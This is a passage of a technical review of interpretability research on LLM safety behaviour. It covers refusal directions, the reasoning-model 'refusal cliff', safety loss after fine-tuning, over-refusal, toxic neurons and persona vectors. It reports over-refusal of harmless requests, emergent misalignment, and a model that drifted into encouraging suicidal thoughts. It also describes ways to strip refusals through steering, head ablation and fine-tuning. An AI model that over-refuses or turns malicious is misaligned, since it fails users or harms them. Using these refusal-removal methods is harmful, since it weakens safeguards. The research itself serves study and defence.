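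The correction worked better in some models than in others. On unsafe videos paired with harmless questions, steering raised the refusal rate from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL, but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL. Four of the five models kept their scores on MMMU, a test of questions about images, but Qwen3.5 9B fell from 50.8% to 38.2%. The paper calls the over-refusal behind this drop modest, which understates the loss of a quarter of the model's score.

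It is also unclear how many of the unsafe images a model should refuse to caption. The labels describe the images, not the requests, and describing a disturbing picture can be legitimate. The experiments show that strengthening a text direction is enough to make a model refuse images, but not that its ordinary refusals of images depend on that direction.

### The refusal cliff

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, and end it with a fixed marker before they answer the user. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked refusal through this text in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*. They trained a linear probe on the last-layer activation at the final token of each of 256 examples, drawn from refusals of AdvBench requests and answers to ordinary chat requests. The probe was over 95% accurate on new examples. They then applied it to every token of the prompt and the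 reasoning.

In reasoning models that often complied with harmful requests, the probe's estimate of the probability of refusal rose gradually and then stayed high through the reasoning. It dropped abruptly over the last few tokens, which belong to the closing marker. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff. Before the drop, the estimate was about as high as in related models with better safety training. Those models, including Phi-4-Reasoning and the reasoning version of Qwen3, had little or no cliff, and in some of them the estimate rose at the end. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the cliff shrank and the models refused more often.

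As with the template tokens, whatever causes the drop at this fixed marker must come from earlier tokens through attention. To find the heads responsible, Yin, Leong and colleagues took each head's contribution to the residual stream at the marker and applied the probe to that contribution alone:

s = w·(contribution of the head) + b

A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal. The score measures only a head's direct contribution, not what later layers do with it, so the researchers also tested the selected heads by setting their outputs to zero and rescaling the result to keep its length stable. Doing this to 3% of the heads reduced poorly aligned models' rate of harmful replies to below 10%. Without intervention, two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had rates between 19% and 38% on the same benchmarks.

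This is causal evidence that some heads work against refusal at the end of the reasoning. Yin, Leong and colleagues acknowledge that it is incomplete, because they did not examine the MLPs and because other components can compensate when a head is removed. Removing many heads can make the output collapse, so they removed no more than 3% when generating text. The replies also need to be checked for coherence when interpreting the fall in harmful ones.

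Fine-tuning gives some further support. The researchers trained the two distilled models on the 700 safety examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000. Harmful replies fell to between 3% and 6%, compared with 1% to 2.5% after training on the full set. Restoring refusal apparently took little training, which is consistent with the models already representing most of what they needed.

### Intention to refuse or recognition of harm

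Yin, Leong and colleagues interpret the high estimate before the cliff as an intention to refuse. But they trained their probe on refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary ones, so its estimate could instead reflect how harmful the request is, as could Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction.

In *When Thinking Backfires* (September 2025), Yan, Xu and colleagues used a better comparison. They computed one vector from harmful and harmless requests, and another from harmful requests that the model refused and ones that it answered. In Qwen3 4B, the first vector separated harmful from harmless inputs at every stage, with reasoning on or off. The second separated refusals from answers when reasoning was off, especially at the end of the user's message and in the empty reasoning section that the template supplies. When the model reasoned, the scores of refusals and answers on the second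 vector overlapped throughout the reasoning.

When the comparison held harmfulness roughly constant, the intention to refuse was no longer readable in the reasoning, but the representation of harm remained. This suggests that the plateau before the cliff reflects recognition of harm more than a settled intention to refuse. But the two studies used different models and layers, and Yan and colleagues averaged over many reasoning tokens, which could hide a brief signal. Training the second kind of probe on the DeepSeek distillations would settle the question. The drop at the marker would be interesting either way, because the well-aligned models don't show it.

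Yan and colleagues call the wider pattern reasoning-induced misalignment. They compared four Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, measuring the share of replies to harmful requests that GPT-4.1 rated at least 3 out of 5 for harm. Reasoning raised this share in every model, from 9.8% to 15.7% in the 8B model and from 7.6% to 23.1% in the 32B model. They noticed that the reasoning often focused on how to carry out the task rather than whether to do so. Making eight models reason carelessly, such as by looking for confirmation of a first answer, raised the harmful share by about 10% on average.

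They also found attention heads in Qwen3 4B that may support refusal. These heads attended to the empty reasoning section just before the first word of the answer when reasoning was off, and to the marker that opens the assistant's turn when it was on. Removing them reduced the refusal score more than removing random heads did. That score comes from the activations, so it is weaker evidence about behaviour than a count of refusals would be.

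### A decision spread over thousands of tokens

Most methods in earlier sections measure refusal at one point, usually the last template token, and many test for it using the first word of the reply. In a reasoning model, that word may not indicate whether the model will refuse. *First Token Matters* (2026) applied a model's output matrix to its intermediate activations at the start of the reasoning to rank possible next words. In the deep layers, words such as "Okay" rose in the ranking and words such as "Sorry" fell, whether or not the model went on to refuse. A direction that makes "I'm sorry" a more likely opening would miss this kind of refusal.

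The reasoning can also change the outcome after that point. For a request x, the probability of refusal is an average over every chain of thought c that the model might write:

P(refuse | x) = Σ P(c | x) · P(refuse | x, c)

An activation at the end of the prompt is computed before the model writes any of the text c. It may help predict which c will follow, but it can't include what the model will later read in its own text. Suppose a model starts out inclined to refuse and has a 0.5% chance of changing course at each of 200 sentences. It will change course at least once in 63% of its replies, so even a perfect measurement of its initial inclination would predict the outcome poorly.

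Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the two factors in this formula by experiment. They steered a version of Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 away from refusal. Steering reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the original reasoning text fixed and 70% when they removed it, so the original text had been helping to sustain the refusals. When the model wrote new reasoning under steering, it reversed 94% of its refusals. The new text alone preserved 48% of this effect after the steering stopped. In this model, refusal therefore depends on both the activations and the written reasoning, and each can influence the other.

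These percentages come from one 8B model, and experiments on Qwen3 in a forum post, *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models*, suggest that the balance may differ in larger models. Ablating one direction did not remove refusal from the 8B and 14B models, but ablating several did. The refusal mechanism may be higher-dimensional in these models, or, as Yang and colleagues' results suggest, a direction computed before the reasoning begins may capture only part of what determines the answer. The post also warns that a model may refuse early and still produce harmful content thousands of tokens later, so a test that checks only the opening of a reply can record the wrong outcome.

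Directions are still useful in reasoning models, since researchers can measure or edit them at every token. But they need to test claims about these directions along the model's path through activation space, not just at a single point. Researchers could stop the reasoning after successive sentences, sample many continuations from each stopping point, and compare the share that end in refusal with the activation's component along the refusal direction there. If the direction represents the decision, the refusal rate and the component should rise and fall together, including at the marker that ends the reasoning.

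## Lost refusals after fine-tuning and refusals of harmless requests

Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model on their own data, such as maths problems or medical questions. The model may then answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, even though the new data contain nothing harmful. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 1.7B on 100 arithmetic word problems. Its average harmfulness score on AdvBench requests rose from 1.24 to 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5.

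### Why an unrelated update should do no damage

Fine-tuning moves a model through weight space, where each weight is one dimension. Suppose that safety depends on relatively few directions in this space. On average, a random update in n dimensions has a fraction d/n of its squared length in any given d-dimensional subspace. With 3 billion weights and 1,000 safety-sensitive directions, that fraction is one in three million. There is no obvious reason why training on arithmetic would favour these directions, so the update should be nearly orthogonal to them and leave refusals intact.

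Springer and colleagues measure damage by how much less likely the model's ideal replies become. Close to the starting weights,

safety loss ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where Δ is the change in the weights and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the probabilities of replies respond to movement in each direction. The sensitive directions are the eigenvectors of F with large eigenvalues. Moving a distance s along one with eigenvalue λ costs ½λs².

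In practice, fine-tuning does far more damage than this account predicts. Springer and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data weakened refusals within five gradient steps.

### How curvature can turn an update

Their explanation is that an update can start out orthogonal to the sensitive directions and then bend towards them. The alignment instability condition has three parts:

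- Low-rank sensitivity: a few eigenvalues of F are large, and the rest add up to almost nothing.
- Initial orthogonality: the first gradient g of the fine-tuning loss has almost no component in the sensitive subspace.
- Curvature coupling: the vector Hg has a substantial component there, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss.

Hg describes how the gradient changes as the weights move along it. After gradient descent for a short time t, the weights have moved by

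Δ(t) = −tg + ½t²Hg + terms of order t³.

The first term has no component in the sensitive subspace, but the second does, so the sensitive component grows as t². The safety loss depends on the square of that component and therefore grows as t⁴.

An example with two weights, a and s, shows how fine-tuning can weaken safety even if it initially leaves the safety-relevant weight unchanged. Both weights start at zero, and the safety loss is 4s², so only s affects safety. The fine-tuning loss is −a − as, with gradient (−1 − s, −a). At the start this gradient is (−1, 0), so training moves only a. As a grows, the second component of the gradient grows in magnitude, and training also increases s. After a short training time t, a is about t and s is about t²/2, so the safety loss is about t⁴.

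For comparison, suppose another task has no curvature but a slight slope along s from the start, so that s = 0.1t. Its safety loss is 0.04t².

| Training time t | Safety loss from curvature | Safety loss from slight direct overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| 0.2 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 0.4 | 0.0256 | 0.0064 |

Each doubling of t multiplies the first loss by 16 and the second by 4. The curvature effect is smaller at the beginning, so it better fits cases where a model seems unharmed for a while and then fails quickly than cases where damage appears almost at once.

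### What the theory proves and what the experiments measure

The t⁴ law is conditional. Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable" when their condition holds, but no one has proved that fine-tuning on arithmetic, or on anything else, meets it.

The proof also has a gap. The quadratic formula for the safety loss has an error of order t³, which the proof subtracts from a term of order t⁴. At t = 0.1, t³ is ten times t⁴, so the lower bound on the loss can be negative at the short times for which the approximation is meant to hold. The two-weight example does not have this problem because its safety loss is exactly quadratic. A full proof would have to show that the cubic error stays small along the training path.

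The sensitive subspace also rotates as the weights change. According to the main text, this adds only constant factors and lower-order corrections. In the appendix, however, the correction is proportional to t², as is the drift, so a large enough rotation could cancel the drift.

The experiments test only part of the theory. Springer and colleagues estimated F for Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B from 100 safe replies and found that the eigenvalues fell off sharply, as the first part of the condition requires. The method guaranteed some of this drop, because an estimate from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

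They also computed an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, from the weight changes that seven datasets produced. When they trained all the weights, the more damaging datasets mostly had higher scores. The exception was a set of 100 ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had selected for its tendency to break safety. It raised harmfulness to about 3.7 in both models, but its overlap score was not clearly higher than those of the benign datasets. With LoRA, which trains small additions to fixed weight matrices, the score was not clearly related to harmfulness.

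A high overlap score doesn't show that curvature caused the overlap, since an update that pointed towards the sensitive directions from the first step would score highly too. The score also rises with the size of the weight change, whatever its direction. Springer and colleagues did not measure curvature coupling, which they consider too computationally demanding, or test whether harm grows with t⁴. Llama 3.2 3B's harmfulness score did not rise after LoRA training on either arithmetic or dialogue summaries. It was 1.10, compared with 1.11 before.

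### Following the refusal cone through fine-tuning

In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) looked for the damage in activations instead of weights. They fitted a refusal cone (a set of directions that each control refusal) to the original chat model, then tracked the cone through fine-tuning in two ways.

In the anchored comparison, the researchers keep the original cone fixed and measure how much of a harmful prompt's activation still lies in the subspace the cone spans. A drop means that harmful prompts activate the original directions less strongly, but the model could have learned to refuse using new ones.

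The other comparison fits a new cone to the fine-tuned model and measures drift, which is how far the new cone's subspace has rotated from the original's. This can detect new directions, but the search may also find a different cone each time it is run. Refitting the cone several times to the unchanged model would show how much drift to expect from the search alone. Drift also misses differences between cones that span the same subspace. For example, the cone between (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the cone between (1, 0) and (0, −1) span the same plane, so the drift between them is zero, although only the first contains (1, 1).

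The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The middle column shows results after fine-tuning with no protection, and the last shows results with the defence that Asif and Amiri propose.

| Measure | Before | Unprotected | RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation's alignment with the original subspace | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Relative size of its component there | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Drift of the refitted subspace | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
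| Attack success | 7% | 41% | 12% |

Both comparisons changed along with attack success, so harmful prompts activated the old directions less and the fitted directions moved. The starting alignment of 0.91 is suspiciously high, though. Alignment is the length of the activation's component in the subspace divided by the activation's whole length, so a handful of dimensions would hold 83% of the squared length of a vector that also has to represent the request's content. Part of the subspace may reflect a large component that all prompts share.

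A model can lose its refusal geometry and still be able to recognise harm. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness scores hardly changed when adversarial fine-tuning taught models to comply.

### Training around the refusal subspace

RefusalGuard leaves the model's weights frozen and trains small edits to its activations, a method called representation fine-tuning. It adds a penalty to the loss for the part of each edit that lies in the original refusal subspace:

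loss = task loss + λ|P(edit)|²

P projects onto the subspace, and λ here sets the strength of the penalty. If the first axis is the refusal subspace, only the first component of an edit is penalised, so the penalty for an edit of (3, 4) is 3²λ = 9λ. The model can still learn the task along the second axis without penalty.

The next table compares RefusalGuard with LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B. It reports attack success on AdvBench and accuracy on the fine-tuning task, except in the first row, where accuracy is on arithmetic word problems.

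| Training data | Attack success, LoRA | Attack success, RefusalGuard | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 70.5% | 0.9% | 76.0% | 67.0% |
| Arithmetic | 36.0% | 3.5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Medical questions | 35.0% | 4.0% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| General instructions | 37.0% | 4.8% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

The protection lowered accuracy on harmless data by about two percentage points. Circuit Breakers and RepBend, two existing defences that also act on activations, limited attack success to 23% and 12% respectively after the ten harmful examples.

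LoRA changes weights while RefusalGuard edits activations, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. A fairer test varies only the penalty's weight, λ. Attack success fell from 41% at λ = 0 to 12% at λ = 0.1 and 7% at λ = 0.5, while average task performance went from 78.1% to 77.2% and then 74.9%. Much of RefusalGuard's protection against attacks therefore comes from the penalty. To show that refusal geometry in particular matters, researchers would also need to penalise other influential directions, such as those along which activations vary most, and check whether this preserves safety equally well.

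These results don't contradict Springer and colleagues' warning that protecting a fixed subspace will fail as the sensitive directions rotate. RefusalGuard applies its penalty at every training step, and because the weights are frozen, the later layers that use the refusal directions stay the same.

### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

Any defence of this kind assumes that training can avoid the safety directions and still learn the task. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, argue that it cannot, at least in weight space. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each, they took the weight difference between the base model and its aligned version and kept the largest singular directions as a candidate safety subspace. They built a second candidate by training the base models only on safe replies.

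Ponkshe and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on maths problems or on harmful replies, and kept only the part of each weight change that lay inside a candidate safety subspace. A subspace specific to safety should contain a larger share of the harmful change than of the maths change, but the two shares were about the same. The part inside the candidate subspace also improved maths and increased harm more than a part of equal size in a random subspace did. They conclude that the candidate subspaces contain directions in which any learning has a large effect.

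Some of the differences are small. With three-quarters of the directions kept, Llama 3.2 1B's harmfulness score after harmful training was 3.66 in the alignment subspace and 3.55 and 3.56 in two random controls. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the score was 1.90 in the alignment subspace, between the controls' 1.92 and 1.83.

Ponkshe and colleagues ran a test closer to a real defence, using a training set in which a fifth of the examples were harmful. They removed the part of the weight change that lay in the alignment subspace, hoping to reduce harmful behaviour while keeping the maths ability. Harmful behaviour and maths accuracy declined together, and maths accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions.

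They also compared the main directions of different weight changes, using a score that is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. All the pairs overlapped more than chance would predict. The overlap was greatest between harmful training and maths training, although one might expect it to be greatest between harmful training and alignment, since harmful training undoes alignment.

The candidate subspaces capture other learned behaviour besides refusal, so they can't settle the question. An aligned model has learned to follow instructions as well as to refuse, and a base model trained on safe replies also has to learn how to reply to a user. Comparing two models trained on the same prompts, with refusals in only one of the datasets, would isolate refusal better.

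The case is weaker for activations. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of activations on maths prompts and on two sets of harmful prompts. The harmful sets sometimes overlapped with the maths prompts at least as much as with each other. But the main directions of a group can miss what distinguishes it from another. Suppose harmful activations are (3, 10) and (3, −10), and harmless ones are (1, 10) and (1, −10). The second axis accounts for over 90% of the squared length in both groups, so their main directions coincide and the overlap is 1. The first coordinate still separates the groups perfectly, and a model could use it to decide whether to refuse. Ponkshe and colleagues' conclusion that safety alignment "is not linearly separable" therefore goes further than their evidence. That evidence does not conflict with the ablation results of Arditi and colleagues, who tested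 the direction between two averages.

Both sides may be right, one about the weights and the other about the activations. A weight can serve many tasks, including writing to the refusal direction, so safety may be hard to isolate in the weights even if refusal depends on a few directions in the activations. RefusalGuard reduces task performance only slightly on harmless data, which suggests that training can avoid those directions and still learn most of a task.

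Ponkshe and colleagues' results on weights also suggest a simpler explanation for lost refusals than curvature. Springer and colleagues computed the Fisher matrix only on safe replies, so the directions they identified as sensitive may be sensitive for every kind of reply. Training on arithmetic would then move the weights along these directions from the first step, and the instability condition's assumption of initial orthogonality would not hold. Researchers could check this by measuring how much of the first gradient lies in the sensitive subspace, which needs no second derivatives.

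### How harmful examples can teach a model to over-refuse

Models lose refusals when harmless fine-tuning examples change how they treat harmful requests. Safety training can have the reverse effect, with harmful examples making a model refuse harmless requests. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) ask why a model still refuses a question such as how to kill the lights in a room when its training data include correct answers to similar questions.

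In Llama 2 7B, the training-loss gradients of individual examples that paired harmful requests with refusals were similar to one another and lay mostly in a few directions. Gradients from plainly harmless requests were more spread out. This fits Labunets's account, in which refusals with the same opening push activations the same way.

The effect of a harmful example on a harmless request x depends on two more gradients. Let g be the gradient for x paired with a helpful answer, and g′ the gradient for x paired with a refusal. The model's preference for refusing x is

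m = log p(refusal | x) − log p(helpful answer | x).

If ḡ is the average gradient of the harmful examples, a training step of size η along −ḡ changes this preference by approximately

η(g′ − g)·ḡ.

The step makes the model more likely to refuse x whenever ḡ is more similar to g′ than to g. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in harmless requests that look risky.

The gradient in a single linear layer helps explain why appearance matters. It is the product of an error signal, which depends on the target reply, and the activation entering the layer, which depends on the request. The dot product of two gradients is therefore the dot product of their error signals times the dot product of their activations. Suppose the error signals of harmful examples have a dot product of 1 with that of a refusal of x, and 0.25 with that of a helpful answer to x. If x is the question about the lights, and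 its activation has a dot product of 0.8 with theirs, then ḡ·g′ is 0.8, ḡ·g is 0.2, and the pull towards refusal is the difference, 0.6. For a question about the benefits of college, with an activation product of 0.1, the pull is only 0.075.

Chen and colleagues also plotted activations along their directions of greatest variation. Harmful requests and harmless requests that look risky were visibly separate at layer 13 but overlapped more in deeper layers. These plots are weaker evidence than the gradients because a two-dimensional plot can hide a separation along other directions.

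### Removing the shared component

Their method, GOAL, finds the ten main directions of the harmful gradients and removes them from the gradients of risky-looking harmless examples:

g̃ = g − Pg,

where P now projects onto those ten directions. Gradients from harmful and plainly harmless examples stay as they are, because weakening the harmful ones could make the model less safe.

The projection therefore changes what the model learns from the correct answers but leaves the pull from harmful examples in place. In two dimensions, let ḡ be (1, 0), g′ be (0.8, 0.6) and g be (0.2, 1), which give the same dot products as the question about the lights. With η = 0.1, the harmful step raises the preference for refusal by 0.06, and a step on the helpful answer lowers it by 0.028. Projection turns g into (0, 1), and the helpful step then lowers the preference by 0.04. Together, the two steps still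 raise the preference, but by 0.02 instead of 0.032. If g had pointed partly against ḡ, for example (−0.2, 1), removing that component would have made the helpful step less effective. The method thus relies on the similarity that Chen and colleagues measured between the two kinds of gradient.

The second part of GOAL is a contrastive loss that separates the final-layer activations of harmful requests from those of risky-looking ones. An ablation study tests the two parts separately. All versions were trained on 500 examples, including 100 harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The table shows how often each model answered harmless requests from XSTest and from OR-Bench-Hard, a more difficult benchmark, along with each model's safety score on JailbreakBench.

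| Model | Training | XSTest answered | OR-Bench-Hard answered | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | original | 69.8% | 62.3% | 90% |
| | SFT | 80.9% | 58.1% | 96% |
| | projection only | 89.8% | 66.0% | 96% |
| | full GOAL | 92.0% | 70.1% | 97% |
| Llama 2 7B | original | 80.0% | 26.5% | 96% |
| | SFT | 89.8% | 66.0% | 96% |
| | projection only | 92.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| | full GOAL | 95.1% | 77.0% | 96% |
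| Llama 2 13B | original | 75.1% | 20.0% | 96% |
| | SFT | 89.8% | 59.0% | 97% |
| | projection only | 91.1% | 70.0% | 97% |
| | full GOAL | 92.9% | 73.0% | 97% |

Compared with SFT, the projection alone raised the share of answered OR-Bench-Hard requests by 6 to 11 percentage points and changed the safety score by at most one point. But in the Llama models, most of the improvement over the original models came from SFT on a few correct examples. The projection helped less on requests from benchmarks outside the training data. On OKTest, it raised the share answered from 74.7% to 85.3% in Gemma, but only from 92.3% to 94.0% in Llama 2 7B, and it did not raise the share in Llama 2 13B.

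The contrastive loss alone also beat SFT on OR-Bench-Hard in all three models, by 3 to 7 points, without projecting any gradients. A reduction in over-refusal therefore doesn't by itself show that gradient overlap was the cause. A more direct test would take single steps on harmful examples, record how the preference m changes for each harmless request, and check whether the model later refuses the requests with the largest increases. All three models date from 2023 or early 2024, and safety training has changed since, so newer models may over-refuse for other reasons.

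## Toxicity, character traits and other safety behaviour

Developers also train models to avoid abusive language, be honest and keep a steady character. Researchers have looked for directions behind these behaviours, starting with toxic language in GPT-2, a 2019 model that only continues text.

### Toxic neurons that survive training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, asked what DPO changes inside GPT-2 medium when it makes the model less toxic. They wrote the output of each MLP as a sum over its neurons:

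MLP(x) = Σ f(kᵢ·x) vᵢ

Neuron i has a key kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. The function f leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero, so a neuron outputs a large multiple of its value vector only when the activation x points in roughly the same direction as its key.

The researchers trained a probe that recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy, then found the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the probe's direction. The closest ones promoted swear words and insults. On 1,199 prompts chosen to draw out abuse, GPT-2's average toxicity score was 0.453 on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting one toxic value vector from the last layer reduced the score to 0.305, subtracting the probe's direction to 0.245, and DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations to 0.208.

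DPO barely changed the weights, and every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value. The toxic value vectors were still there, but their neurons were much less active. Lee and colleagues traced this drop in activity to many tiny changes in earlier layers, which together shifted the residual stream away from the toxic neurons' keys. The null-space account of safety fine-tuning similarly describes a small weight change that leaves the original mechanisms in place.

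If the toxic neurons are intact but less active, amplifying them should bring the toxicity back. The researchers multiplied the keys of seven such neurons by ten, and the toxicity score rose to 0.458, close to its original value.

Lee and colleagues' formula doesn't support their description of this as enlarging the region of activation space that triggers the neurons. Suppose a key is (1, 0) and DPO moves an activation from (2, 1) to (0.2, 1). The neuron's input falls from 2 to 0.2, and a key ten times as long restores it to 2. If DPO had moved the activation to (−0.2, 1), the longer key would have made the input more negative and the neuron would have stayed inactive. Bias terms, which the formula omits, could change this. The test shows that a few neurons are enough to make the model toxic again, but not that DPO reduced toxicity by suppressing them.

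Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested that second claim in four models. In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO and changed nothing else. The toxicity scores in the table come from a different classifier, so the GPT-2 figures don't match the earlier ones.

| Model | Original | Toxic neurons set to DPO values | Probe direction subtracted | DPO |
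|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.310 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.335 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.350 | 0.191 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 but only about 3% in Llama and Gemma. DPO slightly adjusted nearly all neurons, so that between 52% and 58% wrote less along the toxic direction and the others wrote more. Setting only the neurons that wrote less to their DPO values reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and a little less than DPO did in Llama and Gemma. This test is generous because it leaves out the neurons that wrote more along the toxic direction.

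This revision weakens the explanation based on neurons more than the one based on a direction. Subtracting the probe's direction alone achieved between 50% and 94% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. Refusal in Llama-2 looked similar, because disabling a few attention heads did not suppress it, but ablating the direction they all wrote to did. The training data may explain part of the success of subtracting the probe's direction, because the toxic half of each DPO pair came from a text generator steered by a toxicity probe, which favours a shift along the probe's direction.

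### Persona vectors

Character traits such as malice or flattery are harder to identify from single words than toxicity is. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed a general method for finding directions in a model's activations that correspond to such traits, and called these directions persona vectors.

Computing a persona vector requires only a plain-language description of the trait. The model answers questions under system prompts that call for the trait, such as an instruction to be evil, and under prompts that call for the opposite. The persona vector is the difference in mean activations between the two groups of answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists its uses as monitoring the trait and steering the model towards or away from it.

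The vector can also help predict and prevent changes of character during fine-tuning. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that Chen, Arditi and colleagues screened training data by their projection onto the vector, since data that project far along "evil" should push the model that way. They also steered the model towards the unwanted trait during training. Suppose a component of 3 along the vector would lower the training loss. If steering already supplies that component, building it into the weights would not lower the loss further, so the trait should be weaker once the steering stops.

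An independent audit, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), found that this works only in part. Fine-tuning on data that displayed a trait raised its expression from 4–34% to 89–100%. Preventative steering kept the replies coherent but only partially suppressed the trait. Ordinary steering of the original models pushed traits below 6%, usually with little loss of coherence, but the comparison is uneven because those models had never learned the trait. Steering also mostly improved results on refusal benchmarks, with sycophancy in Llama as an exception.

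Traits also overlap with each other. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" have a correlation of 0.60, and steering along the "nervous" vector also makes a model somewhat more careless. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that trait directions reliably shift forced-choice answers, but that an explicit personality description in the prompt consistently overrides them. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models, finds traits that the standard recipe could not extract and rejects the idea that traits work like sliders.

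### The Assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a chat model's default character has a direction of its own. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, with 1,200 replies for each. They computed a vector for each role by averaging the activations over all the tokens of the replies that stayed in role. They then looked for the directions along which these vectors varied most.

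The first main direction was much the same in all three models, with consultants and reviewers at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. The model's default character was only 3% of the way along the range of roles from the consultants' end, but it was somewhere in the middle on the other main directions. The researchers define the Assistant axis more simply, as the average activation in the default character minus the average over the fully played roles.

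Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more willing to adopt another identity completely. Stronger steering often gave them a mystical or theatrical style. Ordinary conversation can cause a similar drift. Coding and how-to questions kept the models in their usual character, but emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own workings moved them away from it. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues reduced such failures by capping, which moves an activation back to the edge of its normal range along the axis whenever it falls outside it.

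They also found nearly identical main directions in the base version of Gemma and suggest that these come from pretraining. But they ran the base model on replies that the chat model had written. Any model that can tell a bard's replies from a consultant's will represent them differently, so the match is stronger evidence that the base model represents this difference than that it would use it to play an assistant.

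### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) found by accident that GPT-4o began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions after they fine-tuned it on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect largely vanished when the training data presented the same kind of code as material for a security course.

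In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after such training. They ranked the features by how much their activity increased, steered with the top 1,000, and kept the ten that best controlled misalignment while making at most 10% of replies incoherent.

The strongest feature was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text activates on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The increase in its activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. The feature was already more active when 5% of the training data were bad, although misalignment scores stayed at zero until the share was larger.

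The misalignment in these models was more than a loss of refusals. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. This version scored 7% for misalignment before fine-tuning, all from a few narrow areas, and afterwards was about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version. A model can therefore comply with harmful requests without being malicious, and fine-tuning can make it malicious even if it has no refusal training to unlearn.

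Even in GPT-4o, the toxic persona was one of ten features linked to misalignment. Several of the others represent sarcasm, and different features produce different kinds of bad behaviour. The toxic persona leads to illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, which the sarcasm features can cause. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar variety in four open models, where steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found stories about villains and domination.

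### Removing the persona during training

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether emergent misalignment requires a structure that exists before fine-tuning. Role and persona vectors come from comparing replies with different text, so they can reflect what the text says as well as who is speaking. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5 14B on the same reply twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Subtracting one set of activations from the other leaves only the effect of the description. The four-dimensional subspaces found this way for four unrelated domains overlapped by 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

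The table shows what happened to broad misalignment when Nadaf removed or added the subspace.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Same, persona subspace removed throughout training | 0.0% |
| Same, random subspace removed throughout training | 27.5% |
| Original model, persona subspace added at the highest usable strength | 45.4% |

Removing the subspace only after training was much less effective, eliminating 36% of the misalignment. The subspace seems to matter more for acquiring the misalignment than for expressing it, though the later edit may just be weaker.

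The edit that produced the perfect score during training also kept the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it may have removed the model's ability to portray any bad adviser. Nadaf studied only one model, but according to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) had already reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32B model by ablating other directions during training. The way the edit is made also matters. In an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt that Nadaf cites, steering a 7B model away from the persona during training, instead of projecting it out, raised misalignment from 24% to 51%.

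### One misalignment direction or several

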